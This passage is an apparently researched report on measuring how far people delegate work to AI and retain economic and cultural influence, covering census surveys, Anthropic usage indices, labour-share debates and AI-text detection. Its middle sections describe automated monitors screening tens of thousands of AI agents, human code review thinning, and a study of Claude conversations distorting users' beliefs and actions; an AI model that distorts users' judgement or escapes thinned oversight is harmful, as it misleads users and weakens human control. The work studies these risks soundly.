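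Growth has been slow on the new question. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and use grew only among firms with at least 20 employees. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share at 19.8% for the period ending 3 May, with 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which breaks down data up to 9 August by firm size, still shows about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI.

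*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. The 32% is the share of workers whose firm used AI, not the share who used it themselves.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes a similar figure once a year. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, 13.5% used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The American and European figures aren't directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks about a list of specific AI technologies.

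A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot would answer yes to the US Census Bureau's question about AI use, and so would an insurer that lets a model settle every claim. The Bureau's longer AI supplement asks about particular functions and tasks, and most firms surveyed said that AI helped their staff with tasks rather than replacing them. But delegation depends more on how closely staff check what the AI produces, which managers may not know.

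### How much users hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index measures delegation more directly. It uses software to sort conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together. Anthropic (2026) gives "translate this document" as an example of automation. Exchanges in which the user only sends corrections, such as asking for a more casual email, also count as automation.

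In September 2025 Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's own software call Claude, and about half of use on the Claude.ai chat service. The chat figure has barely moved since. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation accounted for 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. API automation fell sharply over the same months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how Anthropic's index classifies workflows.

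Delegation may still be growing despite these figures, because users have also moved to products in which Claude works more independently. The main one is Claude Code, which writes and runs software and can do other work. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic compared blog posts and articles written in Claude Code with those written in chat and Cowork, a related product. The median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people handed over the same tasks more completely.

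Suppose people give Claude 100 tasks, all in chat, and 47 of them are automated. A year later, 30 of the tasks have moved to Claude Code, where 27 are automated. The automated share of the 70 tasks still in chat remains 47%, but the overall share has risen to 60%.

Automation is also an imperfect measure of delegation because it doesn't reflect what is at stake. Asking Claude to translate a menu counts as automation, while a minister who discusses a bill with Claude for an hour and adopts its view would probably count as augmentation, though she has handed over far more.

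OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), uses different categories. It classed about 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to do something, such as write a document, and 11% as expressing views or feelings. Requests for information or advice grew faster than requests to do something. This doesn't show that people are delegating less, because someone who asks for advice and always follows it has also delegated the decision. The study covers personal accounts, not the business versions of ChatGPT.

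A firm can take work back from AI only if its staff can still do it. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to their usage records. 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode anyway. The sample is also unrepresentative, since roughly 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

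### Delegation inside one AI company

The fastest measured increase in delegation comes from Anthropic's own research. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

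Even when AI "leads" the work, people still choose the goals and supervise. The index is also less reliable than a headcount, because it could shift if staff wrote up their work differently. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages.

About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. So Anthropic has delegated much of the checking as well as the work. It probably had to, since no staff could read the output of 30,000 agents. Automated monitors may also catch things that tired people miss.

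### When output outgrows the people who check it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at an ordinary software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

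The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
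| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People were doing more checking than before, but much more code was also going in without human review. A monitor that counted only human reviews would have missed that increase.

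None of the obvious signs of poor quality got worse. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also call the company an unusually favourable site because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so other firms may change less.

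Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human stayed at about 80% for those with no trace of AI. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. In the most automated group, which the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

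*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, suggests that developers also hand code review to AI because they face more pull requests than they can read. Between 13% and 23% of respondents, depending on the task, had AI write review comments without a person in the loop.

Code review is unusual because the software records who looked at each change and what they wrote. A bank could apply the same three categories to lending by counting loans an officer questioned, loans an officer approved without comment, and loans no officer saw. The second category would show how much human oversight is a formality, which is hard to learn from a rule that only requires a person to be involved.

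### The one large study of influence

*Who's in Charge?* is the only large source here that tries to measure what happens to people's own judgement. Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion. On the scale for actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and outsourcing many decisions across several areas of life is severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

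The table combines the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary with the study's count of conversations that showed signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
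| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes moderate cases, so its figures can exceed the severe rate. Those figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software development had almost the lowest rate even though it has the most delegation in the other data. This makes sense, because a developer who lets Claude write a function has not handed over a question about her own life.

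The rising trend in users' feedback was steepest around June 2025. Rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about cannot explain all of the increase. Another possible explanation is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so the feedback contains fewer ordinary complaints and these cases make up a larger share. The researchers also warn that their classifiers make errors, that they saw single conversations rather than a person's whole history, and that other companies' assistants may differ.

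Their definition matters more than any of these caveats. It covers only a person's own beliefs, judgements and actions. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, as when people stop navigating by the stars because they have GPS, and neither does living in a world that ignores what one wants. A job applicant whom software has rejected 200 times, and who understands what is happening to her, counts as fully empowered under this definition but as a typical victim of disempowerment under the one Kulveit and colleagues use.

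Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, they suggest, more and more of the economy's work will reflect values that nobody in particular holds. Their study doesn't test this hypothesis.

### Who could stop publishing the figures

| Figures | What they measure | Who could end them | What they miss |
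|---|---|---|---|
| US business survey | Use | Census Bureau, White House budget office, Congress | Farms, government, the self-employed; how decisions are made |
| EU business survey | Use | EU lawmakers and Eurostat | Firms with under ten staff; how decisions are made |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Delegation | Anthropic | Other providers; what users do with the output |
| OpenAI's usage study | Delegation, indirectly | OpenAI | Business accounts; other providers |
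| Anthropic's research index | Delegation | Anthropic | Other developers; every other kind of work |
| Code review study | Delegation of checking | The company that supplied the records | Other firms; slow-appearing defects |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Distortion of users' judgement | Anthropic | Other assistants; influence over institutions |

Official surveys are the hardest to end, though the government shutdown of autumn 2025 interrupted the American one. The budget office renewed that survey for three years on 29 May 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* filing, so the next decision is due in 2028. Companies publish their figures voluntarily. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its research index and bring in outside evaluators, but no law requires it to publish the Economic Index, and a change of management or a bad quarter could end that index.

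The data from AI companies leave out a large part of business use. The Economic Index covers API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it misses firms that use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. It also misses models that firms run on their own machines, whose use no AI company can see. Only the employer can find out how many job applications such a model rejected, and the He study suggests that an employer may have good records but never have added them up.

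Some of the evidence is also disappearing. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend using feedback data, which comes from less typical users. A government that began measuring delegation in 2030 would have no record of 2026 for most firms to compare with its new figures.

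## Which economic indicators could track human influence?

An indicator of human influence has to measure how far the economy still depends on people, whereas figures on AI use and delegation measure what people do with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend unsupervised, and an "AI share" of output. The share of demand that comes from households belongs on the list too, because the economy depends on people's purchases as well as their work.

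| Indicator | Formula | Who has figures |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Pay for work ÷ output | Statistics offices |
| AI share | Income earned by AI systems ÷ output | Economists' models only |
| AI-made corporate decisions | Major decisions AI makes ÷ all major decisions | The companies themselves |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Spending no person approved ÷ all spending | Companies and payment networks |
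| Household demand | Household spending ÷ output | Statistics offices |

### A smaller share of a larger output

Suppose AI triples a country's output while the labour share halves. Prices and the number of workers stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 90 |
| All other income | 40 | 210 |

Workers can buy 50% more than before, so an absolute measure shows a gain. But suppose workers and owners spend the same fraction of their income bidding for a fixed amount of building land. The workers' share of the land then falls from 60% to 30%, in line with their share of income. The same applies to anything else in limited supply, including politicians' attention. Relative disempowerment can therefore happen even while every household can buy more consumer goods.

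The labour share alone would mislead in the other direction, because a fall in it can suggest hardship when there is none. Workers' income is the labour share multiplied by output, so with output at 300 they would be worse off only if their share fell below 20%. A monitor would need to publish both the labour share and workers' income.

### Why automation lowers the share and new tasks raise it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat production as a range of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. They arrange the tasks in order from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top, and machines do every task up to a point I. In the simplest version each task gets an equal share of spending, so the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do:

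labour share = N − I

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which people do 60. If machines take over 20 of those, the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. If ten new tasks that only people can do then replace ten that machines did, people do 50 tasks and the share recovers to 50%. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, so wages can rise while the labour share falls.

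Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States, new tasks brought labour back almost as fast as automation displaced it from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast over the next 30 years. We can't use the formula to predict whether people will keep finding new tasks that AI can't do, which is the crucial question for disempowerment.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, which roughly means that firms switch readily from people to AI when AI gets cheaper. Below 1, firms need people to make use of the extra AI, and the labour share rises.

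### The latest figure and the arguments about it

The labour share of American non-farm businesses was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter. Both statements were correct when the bureau made them, because a revision of the national accounts in between raised the second-quarter figure. A monitor that sounded the alarm at 52.8% would have relied on a figure that has since been replaced.

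econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share*, a post by the former White House economist Jared Bernstein, gives a simple rule. The labour share changes by pay growth, minus inflation, minus productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation and productivity rose 2.1%. The share therefore fell by about 1.1%, or a little over half a percentage point, assuming that businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices.

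The level of the labor share is harder to measure than its change, because self-employed people earn money both from their work and from what they own. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, gives the example of an Uber driver, who supplies time and a car but reports a single income. The table applies four conventions for handling such income to the 2019 American national accounts, excluding taxes on production.

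| Convention | Labour share, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Count all self-employed income as a return on capital | 57% |
| Split it in the same proportions as other income | 62% |
| Count it all as pay | 65% |
| Split it in the same proportions, and subtract depreciation from output | 76% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses another convention. It assumes that the self-employed pay themselves the average hourly wage in their sector and counts the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, estimate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that this remainder grew from under a fifth of self-employed income in 1990 to about half today, which pulls the official series down. They prefer to subtract depreciation and taxes, since neither reaches anyone as income. On that basis, employees get 68.3% of net income, close to the 69% of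 the late 1940s and below the 75% of the 1970s.

Nearly all income from housing counts as capital income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, so including housing lowers the labour share. The official American series leaves out owner-occupied homes. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon corrected for housing, self-employment and the choice of start and end dates. They found no general decline across advanced economies, though the American fall after 2000 remained a puzzle, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). Tax may explain part of that fall. Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to business owners who relabelled their pay as profit.

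Karabarbounis still finds that the labour share has fallen roughly 6 percentage points worldwide since 1980, and thinks technology is the most plausible cause, but notes that many economists disagree. Most of that fall happened before chatbots were in wide use, so a low labour share is weak evidence about AI.

For tracking human influence, workers' share of gross income is fairly clearly a better measure than their share of net income, which excludes depreciation. In the worked example, suppose that nothing wore out at the start, but that 150 of the later 300 goes on replacing worn-out AI chips. Net income is then 150, and workers still get 60% of it. Their share of gross income, however, has fallen from 60% to 30%, because half of output now goes to replacing chips. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost exactly this economy as disempowered. DiSalvo and York's net measure is a reasonable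 guide to who gets the income available for spending.

### The young workers in the payroll data

The labour share changes slowly and combines the pay of trainee programmers and surgeons in one total. Payroll records can show changes sooner. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It follows the same firms throughout and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do.

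Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the data show no sign of widespread job losses.

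Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. This fits the task model, since beginners often do the documented, checkable work that AI handles well.

The sharp rise in interest rates from 2022 and the spread of remote work during the pandemic could also have affected young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms with records back to 2018.

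| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Allowing for education halves it, and the last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero at the usual 5% level. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect young workers mainly through graduate jobs. In the second case, allowing for education removes some of the effect the study is looking for. The data can't show which explanation is right.

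The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, disputed the first version as soon as it appeared. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other American and British research has found similar falls in hiring, but they began in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only on November 30 of that year. In favor of an AI effect, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

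Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would measure only access to certain jobs. A 23-year-old who can't get hired as a programmer and trains as an electrician still has work that people depend on. The result would be more directly relevant to human influence if the gap spread to older workers and to jobs that AI does not currently affect.

### What if people own the machines?

A low labour share is much less worrying if everyone owns some of the capital. Suppose the later economy, with output of 300, has 100 people who split the wages equally. If ten of them own 90% of the capital and the other 90 share the rest equally, each of those 90 receives about 1.1. If all 100 own equal amounts, each receives 3, although the labour share is still 30%.

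The United States is closer to the unequal case. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates of who owns corporate shares, so a monitor could easily report ownership alongside the labour share.

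Broad ownership would probably protect people's incomes better than their influence. Workers can disrupt a firm immediately by stopping work. Shareholders can sell or vote, but selling only passes the shares to someone else, and most small investors hold shares through funds whose managers vote for them. If those managers came to rely on AI to decide how to vote, people could own the whole economy and still have little say in how it is run.

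### An AI share of output

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) explains why AI might deserve its own category. It calls AI "artificial labour" because AI does tasks that would otherwise need workers, but people can own and accumulate it like a machine. AI's share of output is the price of AI services multiplied by the quantity used, divided by output. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the shares of AI, humans and physical capital add up to 100%.

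National accounts don't separate income earned by AI from income earned by human labour. When a law firm pays for AI instead of hiring a paralegal, the money is recorded as the AI company's profits, its engineers' salaries and data-centre depreciation. The engineers' salaries even count towards the labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gives AI about a fifth of the combined income of AI and labour, but that figure is an assumption of the model.

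OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenues in mid-2026 were about $87 billion, less than 0.3% of the $32.2 trillion in American income that DiSalvo and York report. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it includes the two companies' foreign sales and leaves out every other provider.

A better estimate could still be badly misleading, because the AI share depends on price. If AI does the job of a $60,000 clerk for $600, only $600 counts toward the AI share. The other $59,400 goes to the employer's profits or to customers through lower prices. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are currently keeping prices low to grow quickly.

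In their model, a low AI share of income could mean either that people are indispensable or that they are irrelevant. If AI remains a tool that needs people, its share falls towards zero and people keep theirs. If AI can do every essential task, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce resource, and the share of physical capital rises towards 100%, leaving almost nothing for AI software or for people. Statisticians could reduce the ambiguity by counting income from AI chips and robots as part of the AI share, if they could separate those machines from ordinary ones.

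### Decisions and spending without a person

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to measuring influence directly when they propose counting the major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they give no figures. They mention hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as decisions that companies might hand over to AI. A definition of "major" could borrow from securities law, which requires American listed companies to report events such as acquisitions and changes of chief executive to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reporting form could also ask whether AI recommended the decision and whether anyone considered an alternative.

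It is hard to define when a person has "made" a decision. Suppose a board approves 49 of the 50 investments its AI system recommends. The directors may be approving them without much thought, or the recommendations may be good. An auditor could find out by slipping in a few seriously flawed recommendations and counting how many the board catches. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Few boards would volunteer for such a test, and an indicator that relied on companies' own answers would mostly reflect what they were willing to admit.

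Spending is easier to count. Suppose a firm spends $1 million in a month. Its AI purchasing agent places 950 small orders totaling $380,000 without human approval, and a manager approves 50 larger ones totaling $620,000. The unsupervised share of purchasing is 95% by number of orders but 38% by value. If the manager approves orders without reading them, both figures are really closer to 100%. A monitor would have to publish both shares and treat the share by value as a minimum.

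Card networks may soon have some of the data. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let AI agents pay with their own digital credentials, so the networks should be able to tell an agent's purchases from a person's. Their data would leave out bank transfers between companies, which make up most large spending. Unsupervised spending also doesn't always mean lost influence. A household that pays for electricity by standing order doesn't approve each payment, but it still controls its money. The indicator would be more useful if it covered only payments where the AI system chose the supplier or the amount.

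### Who the economy sells to

Household demand as a share of output bears directly on the fear that economic activity will come to serve machines. The share is still about 70% in the United States. In the worked example, if households spend all their wages and a tenth of other income, it falls from 64% to 37%, and most of the remaining output goes to things like data centres.

A low household share of demand can have causes other than AI, which is this indicator's main flaw. In China, households have accounted for only about 40% of demand for years because the country saves and invests so much. How a country's share changes over time is therefore more informative than how high it is.

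Spending also depends on who receives the gains from AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve estimates that each extra dollar of wealth leads the top fifth of earners to spend 0.8 cents more and everyone else 7.5 cents more. Under its assumptions about who owns shares, a dollar of AI profits built into share prices raises consumer spending by about 1.6 cents. People spend a much larger part of each extra dollar of wages.

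*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes a related warning sign called "Ghost GDP", the gap between growth in output and growth in people's incomes after inflation. The paper finds that the gap has widened since 2020. But personal income includes government payments, which distorted the figures during the pandemic. A generous basic income would close the gap, so the indicator would look healthy even if people lived comfortably but had lost their influence. Household demand has the same flaw as an indicator, since a dollar spent from a government cheque counts as much as a dollar spent from wages.

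### Who has the job of counting?

A statute dating from the 1880s requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to gather information about labour, "especially upon its relation to capital". The labour share fits that description well, and the bureau needs no new law to keep publishing it.

Governments have also started to ask for figures on AI's economic effects. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis use data they already collect to study AI's effects on jobs and wages. It also called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to publish regular analyses. The next administration could drop these recommendations. The Hawley–Warner bill on job losses would create a firmer duty, but only to count jobs.

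Since 2020, Germany's labour ministry has run an AI observatory that covers AI's effects on society as well as work. In January 2026 the British government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the labour market. These bodies meet the first test of ownership better than the AI regulators do, because their mandates name AI's effects on workers. But jobs and skills are only indirect measures of influence, and a labour ministry would see little change in its data if everyone kept their jobs while AI made the decisions.

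The most regular tracking comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard, built with ADP's research arm, that updates the figures on young workers every month. ADP could withdraw its data or Stanford could stop the updates, and neither would have to explain why.

The offices that compile national accounts would be the most natural ones to measure an AI share. The revised international rules for those accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, treat AI as a type of software that countries can show separately. That should eventually produce comparable figures on how much countries invest in AI. Measuring what AI earns would take further work, and statisticians have no established method for determining who in a company made a decision.

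## How much of what people read, watch and publish is made by AI?

Nobody keeps accounts of a country's culture the way national accounts record its income. A body tracking human influence over culture would probably start with the share of articles, songs and videos that AI makes. Most AI-made work isn't labelled, so researchers have to estimate that share from the words and sounds.

### Estimating a share without labelling each text

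Language models use some words, such as "delves", far more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the texts people write unaided and in 11% of the texts AI has edited, and a researcher finds it in 3% of a new sample. The share of AI-edited texts in the sample is then:

AI share = (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate) = (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 20%

In a sample of 1,000 texts, the word would appear in 22 of the 200 AI-edited texts and 8 of the other 800, or 30 in total (3%), but the researcher would never learn which texts were AI-edited.

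The human rate comes from texts published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The AI rate is harder to find, because it depends on which model people use and what they ask it to do. If the AI rate is really 6%, the share in the example doubles to 40%. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) explains that Weixin Liang's group at Stanford compares documents with texts known to be human-written or AI-modified. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two studies of this type produced estimates of 18% and 35% for computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

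*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) estimates a minimum for the AI share without needing to know how often AI uses each word. It compares how often words appear with the rate expected from earlier years, just as epidemiologists estimate an epidemic's toll by comparing deaths with the expected number. The gap between the observed and expected rates gives the minimum.

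Holzwarth and colleagues raised that minimum by noting that the share of AI-edited abstracts containing a given word can't exceed 100%. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. At least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or 25%, of abstracts were therefore AI-edited. Counting abstracts that contained any word from a long list raised the estimate to 68%. Nearly every AI-edited abstract contains at least one word from the list, so this minimum is close to the real share.

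In simulations, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the right answer. But the method was given the human rate, so the simulations didn't test its weakest step, which is predicting how people would write now if ChatGPT had never existed.

### Why detectors and word lists go wrong

Detectors that judge one document at a time are a poor basis for accusing anyone of using AI. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) built one of the best open detectors and set it to flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 5.5% of those shorter than about 200 words. If a teacher used it to check 1,000 short essays, 50 of them written by AI, it would flag about 52 of the 950 human-written ones. Even if it also caught all 50 AI essays, just over half of the accusations would be false.

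The same detector can still give a good estimate of the AI-written share of the whole set. It flags 5.5% of human-written essays, 100% of AI-written essays and 10.2% of the set, so the formula gives (10.2 − 5.5) ÷ (100 − 5.5), or about 5%. This only works if the researcher knows the detector's error rates, which vary with the text's length, subject and language.

Detectors can disagree widely about peer reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with EditLens, from the company Pangram, on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference.

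| Verdict on the reviews | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The two detectors differ fivefold on the share of reviews that are fully AI-generated, but much less on the share with any AI involvement (56% and 66%). Nobody knows the true figures. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from EditLens, which classified 21% of all 75,800 reviews at the conference as AI-generated, a figure that could be several times too high.

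Lists of words associated with AI writing go out of date as models and writers change. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words in abstracts from the journal publisher MDPI. The share of abstracts containing "crucial" rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025, while "enhance" kept rising.

In the invented example, suppose a new model uses the word in only 6% of the texts it edits. The observed rate falls to 2%, and a researcher still using the old AI rate estimates that AI edited 10% of texts, though the true share is still 20%. If instead the model stays the same but people pick up the word from AI, raising the human rate to 2%, the estimate rises to 28%. Other people avoid words they associate with AI, which lowers the human rate. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying or avoiding has the stronger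 effect, but they expect these changes in people's own vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing.

### Written text in 2026

Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and found that, by December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of papers showed signs of AI help. A paper counts even if AI polished only one paragraph. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

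Estimates for other kinds of scholarly writing are lower, though the methods differ. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) estimates that at least 7.8% of abstracts were AI-processed in 2024 and at least 33% in 2026. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) classified 19% of 12,101 Japanese grant abstracts from fiscal 2026 as AI-generated. Li and colleagues flagged 25% of sections in papers posted to a large preprint server between January and July 2026, up from 4% in 2023.

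Older estimates of AI use in scholarly writing now look low. The excess-word method gave a lower bound of 13.5% for biomedical abstracts in 2024, while the newer method gives 31% for that year on a different set of papers. Liang's group estimated 23% for computer-science abstracts in September 2024, but that figure is a share of sentences. If AI wrote one sentence in five of every abstract, their method would give 20%, even though every abstract would contain AI text.

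*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, ran two detectors on them and corrected for each detector's errors. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals.

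The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure from the same archive. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages in July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Pew used one of the same detectors but didn't correct for its errors. Visokay and colleagues also included pages in other languages, which should have lowered their figure because English pages contain more AI text. Their error correction and broader definition of AI editing therefore probably explain most of the gap.

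The share is much higher among new web pages, because many pages are older than ChatGPT. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the search-marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI has stayed at about half since early 2025. Even at that steady rate, AI's share of all pages would keep rising as new ones accumulate, so Graphite's plateau is compatible with the rise that Visokay and colleagues found. AI text is less common in American newspapers, where an audit that Visokay and colleagues cite found it in about 9% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers.

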